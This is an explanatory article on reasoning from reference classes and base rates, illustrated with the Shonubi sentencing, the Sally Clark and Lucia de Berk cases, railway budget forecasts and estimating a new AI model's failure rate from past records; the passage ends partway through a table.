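# Judging a single case or a new AI system by the record of earlier similar ones

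## What it means to judge a case by earlier cases

Juries, project planners and AI laboratories all make decisions in which somebody knows how similar cases turned out. A jury must decide whether a defendant committed a burglary, and the prosecutor knows he has two previous burglary convictions. A planner must estimate what a new railway will cost, and the finance ministry has the final accounts of the last forty. A laboratory must decide whether a new AI model is safe to release, and its staff have observed the previous model in use for a year. The earlier outcomes are informative in each case, but people dispute how much weight they deserve and whether the person deciding may use them at all.

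A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. A company makes one by training a very large neural network on text, code, images and other data. The company can then make a successor by training the existing model further, in which case the two may share most of their internals, or by training a new network from scratch with different data, methods and scale, in which case they may share little besides the brand name.

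A few terms recur in all three settings. The *reference class* is the set of earlier cases that someone compares with the present one. The *base rate* is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. If 30 of the 40 railways went over budget, the base rate of overruns is 75%. The *record* is the observed outcomes, along with any gaps, such as unsolved burglaries or unlogged faults. *Case-specific evidence* comes from the present person, event or system rather than from others like it. Examples are a fingerprint on the window frame, a survey of the ground under the proposed line, and the new model's own answers in a test.

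### From a class to a single case

The simplest way to use a record is an argument that logicians call the statistical syllogism:

- Most F are G.
- This is an F.
- So this is probably G.

If the first line includes a number, the conclusion does too. If 75% of railways go over budget and this is a railway, the probability that it will go over budget is 75%. Insurers have priced policies this way since the fourteenth century, often guessing the frequencies instead of counting them. The argument is not deductive, because both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Somebody who predicts an overrun for each of the forty railways will be wrong about ten of them. The argument also depends on an unstated condition that the person making it knows nothing else about this F that would set it apart from the rest.

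That condition almost never holds, because every case belongs to many classes and the rates in them differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of someone who smokes and also exercises regularly, where 3% of smokers and 0.1% of regular exercisers have lung cancer. Both rates are correct for their groups, and the person belongs to both. The problem of choosing between such rates is called the *reference class problem*. The logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, observing that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem also arise for accounts that don't treat probabilities as frequencies, including the one on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. Roberts (2007),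 in *From Theory into Practice*, which introduces a set of papers on the subject to lawyers, remarks that every legal practitioner will have met the problem, though not necessarily under that name. There are statistical and ethical methods for choosing a class, but the syllogism itself does not include one.

### Adding the evidence of the case

The usual measure of the strength of case-specific evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert. The perpetrator left type A blood at the scene, and the accused has type A blood. If the accused is guilty, the blood at the scene was certain to be type A, but if he is innocent, the chance of that equals the share of possible suspects with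 type A blood. If half of them have it, the ratio is 1.0 to 0.5, or 2. If a quarter have it, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not help either side.

Both halves of the ratio matter, which is easy to forget when one is striking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal probabilism describes a child abuse case in which a prosecutor shows that the child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the ratio is 1 and the rocking is not evidence of abuse.

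Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of information. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. Suppose that blood at a crime scene matches the defendant, and that 5% of people who did not leave it would match by coincidence. Whoever left it is sure to match, barring laboratory errors, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. Suppose too that before the test the defendant was one of 100 people equally likely to have left the blood, so his prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

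The probability is 17% because about five of the other 99 people would also match, and the test gives no way to distinguish the defendant from them. Many people would have said 95%, since only one person in twenty matches by coincidence. That answer would be about right if the odds had been even before the test. Leaving out the prior odds is called the *base rate fallacy*. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the match because 17% is low, even though the match raised the probability from 1%.

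In this scheme a base rate typically supplies the prior odds and case-specific evidence supplies the likelihood ratio. Evidence is case-specific if it comes from the case itself, such as this defendant's blood, even if interpreting it depends on what is known about other people. The 5% in the example came from testing other people's blood, and a jury that trusts an eyewitness relies on some idea of how often witnesses in general are right. Several legal scholars have concluded that all evidence works by putting the defendant into a class with others, and that the contrast between statistical and individual evidence is therefore confused. The contrast can still hold if all evidence works this way, because it is about where the evidence came from.

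### The same actor's record and other actors' records

The burglar's two convictions are a record of the same actor, while the accounts of forty railways are a record of other actors, and each kind of record requires a different assumption. Judging someone by their own past assumes that whatever led them to act as they did is still present. If the record is of other people, we have to assume that the person resembles them in the respects that matter, which is the reference class problem again.

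Both kinds were used in the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, a case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Shonubi was carrying 427.4 grams of heroin in 103 swallowed balloons when officers arrested him at New York's JFK Airport in December 1991. He had made seven earlier trips between Nigeria and the United States, and his sentence depended on how much he had smuggled in total. One calculation multiplied the load he was caught with by the number of trips, which gives just under 3 kilograms for the seven earlier ones. The prosecution's expert, Dr. Boyum, instead used the loads of 117 Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport in the preceding fifteen months. He drew sets of seven loads 100,000 times and calculated a 99% probability that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams before his last trip.

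Neither calculation is obviously better. The one based on Shonubi's own conduct rests on a single observation, because nobody weighed what he carried on his other trips. Boyum's rests on 117 observations, but none are of Shonubi. Both also assume that he carried heroin on every trip, and a larger sample of other people's loads would not test that assumption.

The value of a same-actor record also depends on the rest of the evidence. Suppose a man has a history of beating his wife, and she dies. If the other evidence shows that she fell down an escalator at a shopping center, his history has almost no bearing on whether he killed her. If she died of injuries at home, and the question is whether she fell on the stairs or he attacked her, the same history matters a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal evidence uses these two cases to show why some scholars refuse to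 give an item of evidence a fixed value.

An earlier AI model falls somewhere between the two kinds. If the laboratory made the new model by training the old network a little further, the old model's behaviour is close to a record of the same actor. If it trained a new network from scratch, the old model is more like another product from the same factory.

### Findings about the past and predictions about the future

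The jury asks whether something happened, while the planner and the laboratory ask about things that have not happened yet. Bayes' rule applies to both kinds of question, as long as a probability about the past means a degree of belief given the evidence. The two kinds differ in the form their answers must take.

English judges have spelled this out in care proceedings, where a court decides whether the state may take a child away from its parents. In the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described fact-finding as a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1. A court cannot find that something might have happened. If it remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses. The UK Supreme Court contrasted this with prediction in *In re S-B (Children)* (2009). Whoever alleges a past fact must show that it more likely than not occurred, but a prediction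 needs only enough likelihood to justify preventive action. That threshold depends on the harm, so a smaller chance justifies immediate action if the child may be killed than if the child may not be sent to school.

A court must decide for one side or the other even when the evidence leaves doubt, so it needs a *standard of proof*, a rule for how strongly the evidence must support a claim before the court may treat it as true. The rule is usually "more likely than not" in civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal cases. Some theorists derive such thresholds from how bad each kind of error is. On their account, a court should convict when the odds of guilt exceed the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If the wrongful conviction is nine times as bad, the odds must be better than 9 to 1, a probability above 90%. If the two errors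 are equally bad, as they may be in a civil dispute, any probability above 50% is enough. Even a probability above the threshold may not be enough, and theorists of proof have long puzzled over whether a very high base rate could ever support a verdict without case-specific evidence.

English law kept a single standard of proof for findings of fact in care proceedings, although the cost argument suggests that the threshold should move with the stakes of each case. In *In re B*, Baroness Hale said that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences should alter the standard, as the legal publication Family Law reported in *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008).

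A forecast needs no threshold. The planner can report a 75% chance of an overrun, and a cautious ministry and a reckless one can use that figure to make different decisions. The laboratory's judgement about the new model is also a forecast, but the laboratory must then decide whether to release the model, so it needs a threshold for acting. The threshold in *In re S-B* fits this decision better than a criminal court's. The worse the possible harm, the smaller the chance of it that should be enough to hold the model back.

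Findings also determine what goes into a record. In *In re B*, the trial judge could not decide whether the alleged abuse had taken place. As vLex's text of *Re S-B (Children) (Care Proceedings)* recounts, the Lords unanimously rejected the suggestion that a "real possibility" of past abuse was enough, and held that only a proven past event can be the basis for finding future harm likely. An English family judge who thinks it 40% likely that a father hurt a child must therefore proceed as if he had not, while a forecaster would include that 40% in an estimate of what the father might do next. The forecaster's method should be more accurate, but it would also allow parents to lose a child over something nobody had proved.

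### Three forms of prejudgment

Prejudgment is letting the record settle a case, so that evidence about the case itself is not sought, not weighed or cannot change the result. It can favour the person or system being judged as easily as it can count against them. Starting from a base rate is not in itself prejudgment, because later evidence can still change the estimate. The defendant whose blood matched started at 1% because there were many other candidates. The match raised that to 17%, and a second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise it to about 80%.

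In terms of Bayes' rule, treating the record as conclusive means assigning a prior probability of 0 or 1. Prior odds of zero stay at zero whether one multiplies them by 20 or by a million. If an inspector holds that a manufacturer with a spotless history *could not* have shipped a dangerous product, no test result can change his mind.

A record can also cut an inquiry short or bias how evidence is read, even when the person in charge is willing to change their mind. Detectives learn that a convicted burglar lives next door and stop looking for anyone else. A laboratory drops a safety test because the last three models passed it. In both cases, contrary evidence would have been persuasive, but nobody looked for it. Bias in reading the evidence is harder to notice. Suppose the odds against a suspect are 1 to 3, and a witness gives a vague description that fits him no better than it would fit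 an innocent man. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of guilt should stay at 25%. A detective who knows the suspect's history may think the description is a good match and give it a ratio of 3, which raises the probability to 50%. The detective has then counted the history twice, once in the prior odds and again in reading the description.

Finally, a rule or a right may forbid using a record even when the record is accurate and the reasoning is sound. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 404 bars evidence of an earlier crime when it is used to show that the defendant has a certain character and acted in keeping with it on the occasion in question. Lawyers call this reasoning a *propensity inference*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that past behaviour has no bearing on the probability of present behaviour, and explains the rule as a ban, for moral or policy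 reasons, on a form of argument rather than a type of fact. A similar objection applies to prior odds drawn from demographic statistics, because they would put innocent members of a group with a higher crime rate at greater risk of conviction than other innocent people on identical evidence. This kind of objection doesn't apply to the planner, because a railway has no right to an estimate on its own merits and isn't wronged by a comparison with forty others.

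## Choosing which earlier cases count as similar

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the best-known rule for choosing a reference class in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He advised using the narrowest class that contains the case and has reliable statistics. For the smoker who exercises regularly, that means using figures on smokers who exercise rather than on smokers in general, because the narrower figures reflect more of what is known about the person.

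Each feature added to the definition of the class makes its members more like the present case but leaves fewer of them to count. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give the example of an insurer who wants to know the chance that a customer called Alice will die within a year. If the insurer counts only people identical to Alice, the class is empty. The insurer has to include people who differ from her in some respects, and there are many ways to choose which differences to allow.

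Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert borrow an example from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger. A thousand people are at a rodeo, and only ten of them paid. Ten of the spectators are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so there are no others to compare him with. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% going by the whole crowd, 33% by the Canadians and 10% by the scouts.

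Reichenbach thought that nobody should draw a conclusion in such a case without learning more about the overlap. In this example, we can work out from the totals that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. That can only be Alfred. This is presumably an accident of the numbers. If twenty people had paid, we could not tell whether Alfred was one of them.

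Henry Kyburg, a later philosopher of probability, refined the rule by replacing single rates with ranges, which are wider when there are fewer cases. A narrow class with a handful of members might have a range of 10% to 60%, and a broader class a range of 19% to 21%. Kyburg would use the broader class here, because its range lies inside the other and the narrow class gives no reason to think the rate is different. When neither range lies inside the other, he would use the narrower class if the broader one contains it, but if neither class contains the other, as with the scouts and the Canadians, he would report a range that covers both, which may be too wide to help anyone decide.

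Some people hope to avoid the problem by treating a probability as a degree of belief. Hájek replies that the accounts of probability that escape the problem are "no-theory" theories, which leave it unclear why anyone should be guided by probabilities. If the only requirement is that a person's degrees of belief are consistent with one another, nobody has to choose a class, but a juror who asks how likely Alfred is to have paid gets no advice. If beliefs should also fit the known frequencies, somebody has to choose which frequencies. Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if all probabilities are conditional. The probability that Alfred paid given that he is a scout and the probability given that he is Canadian are then separate quantities that can differ without contradiction, but the juror still has to decide which one to act on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and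 Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar reply to a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities about individual patients as degrees of belief.

### The eight trips of Charles Shonubi

The choice of class made a difference of years in the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom a jury convicted of importing heroin in 103 balloons he had swallowed. A chemist weighed the contents of four balloons and estimated the total at 427.4 grams. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, the judge also had to count drugs from related trips for which Shonubi had not been charged. A first offender faced 78 to 97 months in prison for 400 to 700 grams, and 151 to 188 months for three kilograms or more.

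Shonubi earned $12,000 a year collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge. His passport showed five trips to Nigeria in fifteen months, but his employer's records showed absences for eight, which suggested a second passport. He could not explain how he had paid for eight tickets at $900 or more each. Judge Jack Weinstein found that Shonubi had made eight smuggling trips. He multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months.

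In *United States v. Shonubi*, Cardamone (1993), writing for the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, accepted that Shonubi had carried heroin on each of eight trips. He rejected multiplying 427.4 grams by eight because nothing proved that Shonubi had carried that amount every time. He required "specific evidence" of quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

The case went back to Weinstein, and the government now relied on Dr. Boyum's data about 117 other Nigerian smugglers. Their loads ranged from 42 to 1,225 grams, with a mean of 432.1 and a median of 414.5, so Shonubi's last load was typical. Michael Finkelstein, the defence's expert, objected to the choice of data rather than the arithmetic. He argued that Boyum had measured how loads vary between smugglers, when the court needed to know how they vary over one smuggler's career. Shonubi might have started small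 and carried more as he got used to it. Smugglers with large loads may also be more likely to get caught, in which case the 117 carried more than smugglers usually do. Weinstein (1995) sets out the objections at length in *United States v. Shonubi*.

Weinstein had also appointed two experts, David Schum and Peter Tillers. They pointed out that Boyum's 100,000 simulated careers contained no more information than the 117 arrests behind them. They also thought it wrong to draw the seven loads independently, because what a man swallows on one trip has a bearing on the next. Schum spent three hours filling 103 balloons with powdered sugar and concluded that hardly anyone could swallow that many on a first attempt. Schum and Tillers then produced their own estimates, which appear below beside the original multiplication and Boyum's figure.

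| Assumption about the seven earlier loads | Total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Each equal to the last load | 3,419 g |
| Random draws from the 117 loads (99% chance of at least this total) | 2,518 g |
| 300 g each, the bottom of the commonest 100-gram range among the 117 | 2,527 g |
| Equal increases from the smallest of the 117 loads | 1,930 g |
| Slower increases from the same starting point | 1,479 g |

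(The series with equal increases adds up to about 1,878 grams, slightly less than the experts' figure.) Even within one class, the answer depended on choices that nobody had a principled way to make. The figure of 300 grams a trip came from sorting the loads into 100-gram ranges. With 200-gram ranges, the same method gives 400 grams a trip, or 700 grams more in total.

Weinstein doubted that Shonubi had started with small amounts. He asked the other judges in his district to rate several hypotheses about heroin swallowers from 1 to 5. They gave an average of 4.3 to the idea that smugglers start close to their maximum, and 2.4 to the idea that they build up to it. A drug enforcement agent, James Glauner, testified that a courier needed to carry about 125 grams just to cover the costs of the trip.

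Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. Newman (1997), the judge who overturned this calculation, summarizes it in a footnote in *United States v. Shonubi*. Weinstein put the chance that Shonubi was carrying heroin at 99% for the eighth trip, 95% for the seventh, and five points less for each trip before that, down to 65% for the first. He multiplied each chance by a cautious estimate of the load, then added the results only for trips whose chance met a given standard of proof. The total was 752 grams under proof beyond reasonable doubt, which he set at 95%, and 2,110 grams under "more likely than not". With an increase for lying under oath, the sentence was again 151 months.

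Newman, writing for the Second Circuit, rejected this too. He held that specific evidence had to concern Shonubi's own dealings, and that the records of 117 other people did not, although they arguably gave some basis for an estimate. He thought courts should demand better evidence of uncharged conduct, mainly because the Guidelines punish it as severely as if a jury had convicted the defendant of it. He refused to give the government a third chance to produce such evidence.

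Weinstein then sentenced Shonubi to 97 months, based only on the heroin from the last trip and an increase for perjury. In *United States v. Shonubi* (Weinstein, 1997), he called the result "compassionate, just and sensible" but objected to the reasoning, because the Federal Rules of Evidence have no category of "specific" evidence.

### Whether any class is the right one

*Is it a crime to belong to a reference class* (Colyvan, Regan and Ferson, 2001) uses the case of Shonubi, a Nigerian heroin smuggler who flew into JFK, to argue that no reference class is privileged. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the average toll collector presumably imports no heroin.

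Nobody would use the toll collectors, though, because once the court knew that Shonubi had smuggled heroin, his day job had no obvious bearing on how much. Some classes are better than others, and the difficulty is choosing among the plausible ones. Smugglers on their first few trips, or smugglers who worked for the same trafficker, would have been a better class for estimating Shonubi's first few loads. But the customs data gave only each smuggler's name, age and sex, and the weight of heroin carried.

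How much the choice of class matters depends on the question. Weinstein's second finding needed a total of at least 1,000 grams, and every estimate in the table is above that. Even seven loads of 125 grams, which would barely have paid for the flights, would have reached 1,000 grams when added to the last load. Whether Shonubi passed 3,000 grams does depend on the class. Boyum's figures give a chance of over 75% that he did, while both series with rising loads fall well short of that total. A court concerned only with probability could therefore have found at least 1,000 grams without choosing between these classes, as long as it was confident that he had carried heroin on all or nearly all of the trips.

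Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American scholars of evidence, make a more general argument in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence* (2007). They argue that statistics cannot determine how much evidence should influence a court (its probative value), because every statistic presupposes a class and nothing in the facts singles one out. The only class that fits a case perfectly contains just that case, so the rate in it is either 0 or 1, and the court is trying to find out which. They conclude that choosing the class is a matter of argument and, in the end, judgement.

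Schum and Tillers came to much the same view in their report to Weinstein. They wrote that the decision depends on whether the arguments for using a class seem reasonable and whether the arbitrary choices involved strike the judge as "outlandish". Once somebody had made that judgement, though, the statistics were informative. For Shonubi's total to be under 1,000 grams, he would have had to average less than 82 grams on his first seven trips, and only one of the 117 smugglers had carried less than 100. Without the data, the court would have known the size of one load but not whether it was unusual.

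### Comparing classes by how well they predict

In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) proposes a way to make the judgement less subjective. He imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and must show that the spill doubled her risk. She compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, which makes her background risk low. The company that spilled the chemical points out that she smokes, which makes her background risk high. Both classes are reasonable, and a jury has no obvious way to choose between them.

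Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as what statisticians call model selection. Suppose somebody wants to predict students' grades from the hours they study. A straight line through the data may miss a real curve. A very wiggly line will pass closer to every point, but only by following random variation that will not recur, so it will do worse on the next group of students, a problem called overfitting. A very narrow reference class also overfits, while a very broad one can miss real patterns, as the straight line does. Statisticians have developed scores that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity, and Cheng would have courts use them to compare the classes that the two sides propose.

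One of the best-known scores is the Akaike information criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and *L* is the probability of the observed outcomes if those estimates are right. A lower score is better.

Suppose there are 1,000 earlier cases, and 200 of them were positive. Forty of the 1,000 share some feature with the present case, and 12 of those were positive. One side says that the rate for the present case is 20%, and the other says that it is 30%. The 20% side needs one rate for all 1,000 cases:

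ln *L* = 200 ln 0.2 + 800 ln 0.8 ≈ −500.40

AIC ≈ 2 + 1000.8 = 1002.8

The 30% side needs two rates, 30% for the forty and 188/960, or 19.58%, for the rest:

ln *L* = 12 ln 0.3 + 28 ln 0.7 + 188 ln 0.1958 + 772 ln 0.8042 ≈ −499.22

AIC ≈ 4 + 998.4 = 1002.4

The model with two rates scores better by only 0.4 points, and a common rule of thumb is that models within about two points of each other both remain plausible. If 11 of the forty had been positive instead of 12, with 200 overall as before, the score for two rates would have been about 1003.4 and the single rate would have scored better, so one case would have changed the estimate from 30% to 20%. The result also depends on the choice of score. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, has a heavier penalty for each extra rate, and under it the single rate scores better by about 4.5 points.

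Kyburg's method is just as sensitive here, because the choice of class depends on the formula used to calculate the ranges. The usual textbook formula gives the forty cases a 95% range of about 16% to 44%. That contains the range for all 1,000 cases, 17.5% to 22.5%, so Kyburg would use the broad class. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate, raises the bottom of the range for the forty cases to 18%. That range no longer contains the one for all 1,000, so he would use the narrow class.

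With ten times as many cases and the same rates, using two rates would give a better Akaike score by more than 21 points, which would settle the matter. The method can therefore show whether a distinction improves prediction, provided there are enough cases on both sides of it. If there are too few, as here, the near tie means that neither side in court can claim that the data favour its class.

Cheng argues that a court only has to decide which of the two sides has proposed the better class. It doesn't need to find the best class, which he agrees nobody can do, because nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything. He also argues that intuition is of little help to jurors in choosing between the classes lawyers will propose. Jurors can already tell a sensible class from a silly one, such as women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive a red car, but he says lawyers who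 expect sceptical jurors will never propose the silly one. They will propose two plausible classes that conflict.

These replies depend on two opponents looking for each other's weak points. But a planner or a laboratory often chooses all the candidate classes itself, and the best of them may still be poor. The method also needs data on the feature in dispute. For example, it could not test whether experienced smugglers carry more than beginners, because the customs service had not recorded how many trips each smuggler had made.

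People can also search for a class that suits them. If the true rate is 20% and a feature has nothing to do with the outcome, the chance that 12 or more of 40 cases with that feature will be positive is still about 9%. A lawyer who tries ten unrelated features like this has about a 60% chance of finding at least one that looks as good as the one in the example. The score has no penalty for the nine features the lawyer left out.

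### Many predictions at once

A hospital that predicts which patients will need readmission makes thousands of predictions and can check them against what happened. Roth and Tolbert show that having so many checkable predictions changes the problem. They consider two models that each give every patient a probability. Both match the observed rates in every group anyone has thought to check, but they often disagree about individual patients. This looks like Alfred's case repeated thousands of times.

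Their solution is to use the patients on whom the models disagree as a reference class, such as all those for whom the second model's prediction is well above the first's. Suppose these are a tenth of all patients, and the average prediction for them is 30% from the first model and 50% from the second. Whatever the true rate is, at least one model's average must be wrong by ten points or more. If 45% of these patients came back, the first model's average was 15 points too low, and the hospital can raise that model's predictions for this group by the same amount.

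That correction lowers the first model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not). The hospital then looks for the next group on which the models disagree. Each correction lowers the score by at least some minimum amount, and the score cannot go below zero, so the process must end, leaving two models that rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that making two fairly good models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of people would take on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases.

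This result is strong where there are tens of thousands of similar cases, but it could not have helped a court with 117 smugglers or a ministry with forty railways. Roth and Tolbert also say that it does not settle the single case. Two models can both put Alice's risk at 12% and match the observed rates in every group anyone has checked, and a further fact about Alice might still put her in a class with a quite different rate. In a related argument about fairness, Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the common claim that a risk score means the same thing for members of two groups if it matches the observed rates within each. Hu's reason is that every person also belongs to many other groups.

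### A procedure for choosing

No formula chooses the class, but a few habits make the choice easier to defend and harder to manipulate.

1. Name the outcome exactly. "More than 1,000 grams" and "more than 3,000 grams" turned out to be very different questions about Shonubi. A planner should likewise say whether an overrun means any excess over the budget or, for example, more than 20%.

2. List the features that plausibly cause the outcome, or that reliably go with its causes. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident from the memoirs of the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of a Washington club where most of the attendants were black. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. She had judged him by the class of black people in the building, although every attendant wore a uniform and he did not. US courts also ask which features matter when they decide whether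 earlier accidents have "substantial similarity" to the present one.

3. Write down the class before looking at its rate. Otherwise it is too easy to keep adjusting the class until the rate looks right, as the lawyer with ten features did. If the data later give a good reason to change the class, report both versions.

4. Work out the answer under two or three rival classes and report all of them. Forecasters often disagree about the right class for a project, and this shows how much the disagreement matters.

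Suppose the planner finds that 75% of all forty railways went over budget, as did 80% of those with long tunnels and 70% of those built in the last fifteen years. A ministry that sets money aside whenever an overrun is more likely than not would do so whichever class the planner used. If its threshold were 78%, the decision would depend on whether the tunnels matter more than the construction date, and the planner should tell the ministry so and look for evidence.

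## Turning a record of earlier cases into a probability

Suppose 30 of the planner's 40 railways went over budget. An estimate of 75% for the next one is right only if nothing about the 40 matters except the count. If the 10 that kept to budget were the 10 most recent, the count would be the same, but few people would put the chance of an overrun as high as 75%.

Statisticians call cases *exchangeable* when the probability someone gives to a sequence of outcomes depends only on how many projects overrun, not on which ones. One overrun followed by two projects on budget must then be as likely as two on budget followed by an overrun. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who regards an endless series of cases this way must reason as if each had the same unknown chance of the outcome, independently of the others. The record is useful because it is evidence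 about that chance. The new case has to belong to the same series, though, so a planner who knows that the next rail line will use untried signalling can't simply use the old rate.

### Short records and spotless ones

If only two railways exist and both went over budget, the observed rate is 100%, but nobody should be certain about the third. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed what we now call the *rule of succession*:

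probability for the next case = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Here *n* is the number of earlier cases and *s* is how many had the outcome. Two out of two gives 3/4, and 30 out of 40 gives 31/42, or about 74%. The formula follows from assuming that, before the first case, every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with the outcome and one without. They barely change the result when there are forty real cases, but they change it a lot when the record is short or the outcome is rare. With no earlier cases, the formula gives 1/2, which would be an absurdly high starting probability that a nurse is a murderer.

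Suppose an AI model has completed 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. Under the rule, the chance of failure on the next task is 1 in 3,002. Another common starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a case of each kind instead of a whole one, which gives 1 in 6,002. We cannot determine from the record which assumption is better.

It is often more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be without making the clean record surprising. If each task has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the bound:

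(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in those tasks would have been less than 5%. If the laboratory then ran a million similar tasks, a thousand failures would still be consistent with its earlier record.

### Small classes inside large ones

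In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 200 were positive, including 12 of the forty with some shared feature, and a single case decided whether the estimate was 30% or 20%. *Partial pooling* avoids this jump by drawing the small class's rate towards the large one's:

estimate = (*s* + *kr*) / (*n* + *k*)

In this formula, *r* is the rate in the larger class and *k* is the weight given to that rate, measured in cases. Laplace's rule is the same formula with *r* = 1/2 and *k* = 2. The more cases the small class has, the less the larger class affects the answer.

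The right *k* depends on how much the true rates of small classes like this one differ. If they have a standard deviation of five percentage points around 20%, the usual formula, *r*(1 − *r*) divided by the variance, minus 1, gives *k* = 63. The estimate for the forty cases is 24.6/103, or about 24%. With 400 cases and the same 30% rate, it would be about 29%. If the standard deviation is ten points instead, *k* drops to 15 and the estimate for the forty rises to 27%. Choosing *k* well therefore requires data on other small classes. Without them, the method only replaces one judgement with another, the choice of *k*.

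### Correcting the count

All of these formulas assume that every failure was noticed. If staff notice only half of serious failures, 3,000 tasks provide as much evidence as 1,500 tasks with every failure noticed, and the bound doubles to 1 in 500. In general, the bound is 3/(*dn*), where *d* is the share of failures that somebody notices. AI laboratories have discovered some incidents only months after they happened, so *d* can be well below 1. A laboratory can estimate *d* by planting known failures and counting how many its staff catch.

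Cases with a common origin also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Suppose all seven earlier models had the same fault. The rule of succession gives a probability of 8/9 that the next one will have it. But if all seven inherited the fault from one original network, they may carry no more information than a single case, and the rule then gives 2/3. When the cases are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, seven cases count as 1.75 independent ones, and the estimate is 73%. These lower estimates apply to a new model with a different origin. If the eighth model comes from the same network as the others, the seven are direct evidence about what that network passes on, and 8/9 is a better estimate.

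The third correction is for cases that came to attention because they looked striking. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (Green, Gill, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, gives the example of 1,000 events falling at random over a year. The chance of eight or more on a particular day is under 1%, but the chance that some day will have eight or more is about 93%. Somebody who picks out the busiest day and then calculates how likely that day was to be so busy will get a misleadingly small answer. The calculation should cover all the places where a cluster could have appeared. If a run of deaths has a one in ten million chance of happening to any given nurse, and there are ten million nurses, the chance that it happens to at least one of them is about 63%.

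### Sally Clark and the multiplied risk

In 1999, an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died suddenly about a year apart. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two natural deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He got this number by taking the chance of one cot death in an affluent, non-smoking household, given as 1 in 8,543, and multiplying it by itself.

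That multiplication is only valid if one death has no bearing on the chance of another. An inherited illness or something in the home could easily make a second death more likely after a first. If the second were ten times as likely, the figure would be 1 in 7.3 million, and nobody had shown what the right multiple was. In choosing the class, Meadow also took account of features that lowered the Clarks' risk, but not of the fact that both babies were boys, which raised it.

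Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent, because double murders of babies by their mothers are also very rare and the jury needed to compare the two explanations. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003, after her lawyers discovered that a pathologist had not disclosed test results pointing to a possible infection in the second child.

### Lucia de Berk and the collected cluster

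People were already gossiping about the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk's hard childhood and striking personality when a child in her care died suddenly. Officials at the Juliana Children's Hospital then identified eight more deaths or resuscitations on her shifts as suspicious, and investigators found others at hospitals where she had worked before. Police arrested her in December 2001. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the figures that reached the court. In these figures, an incident is roughly a death or a resuscitation.

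| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents on her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

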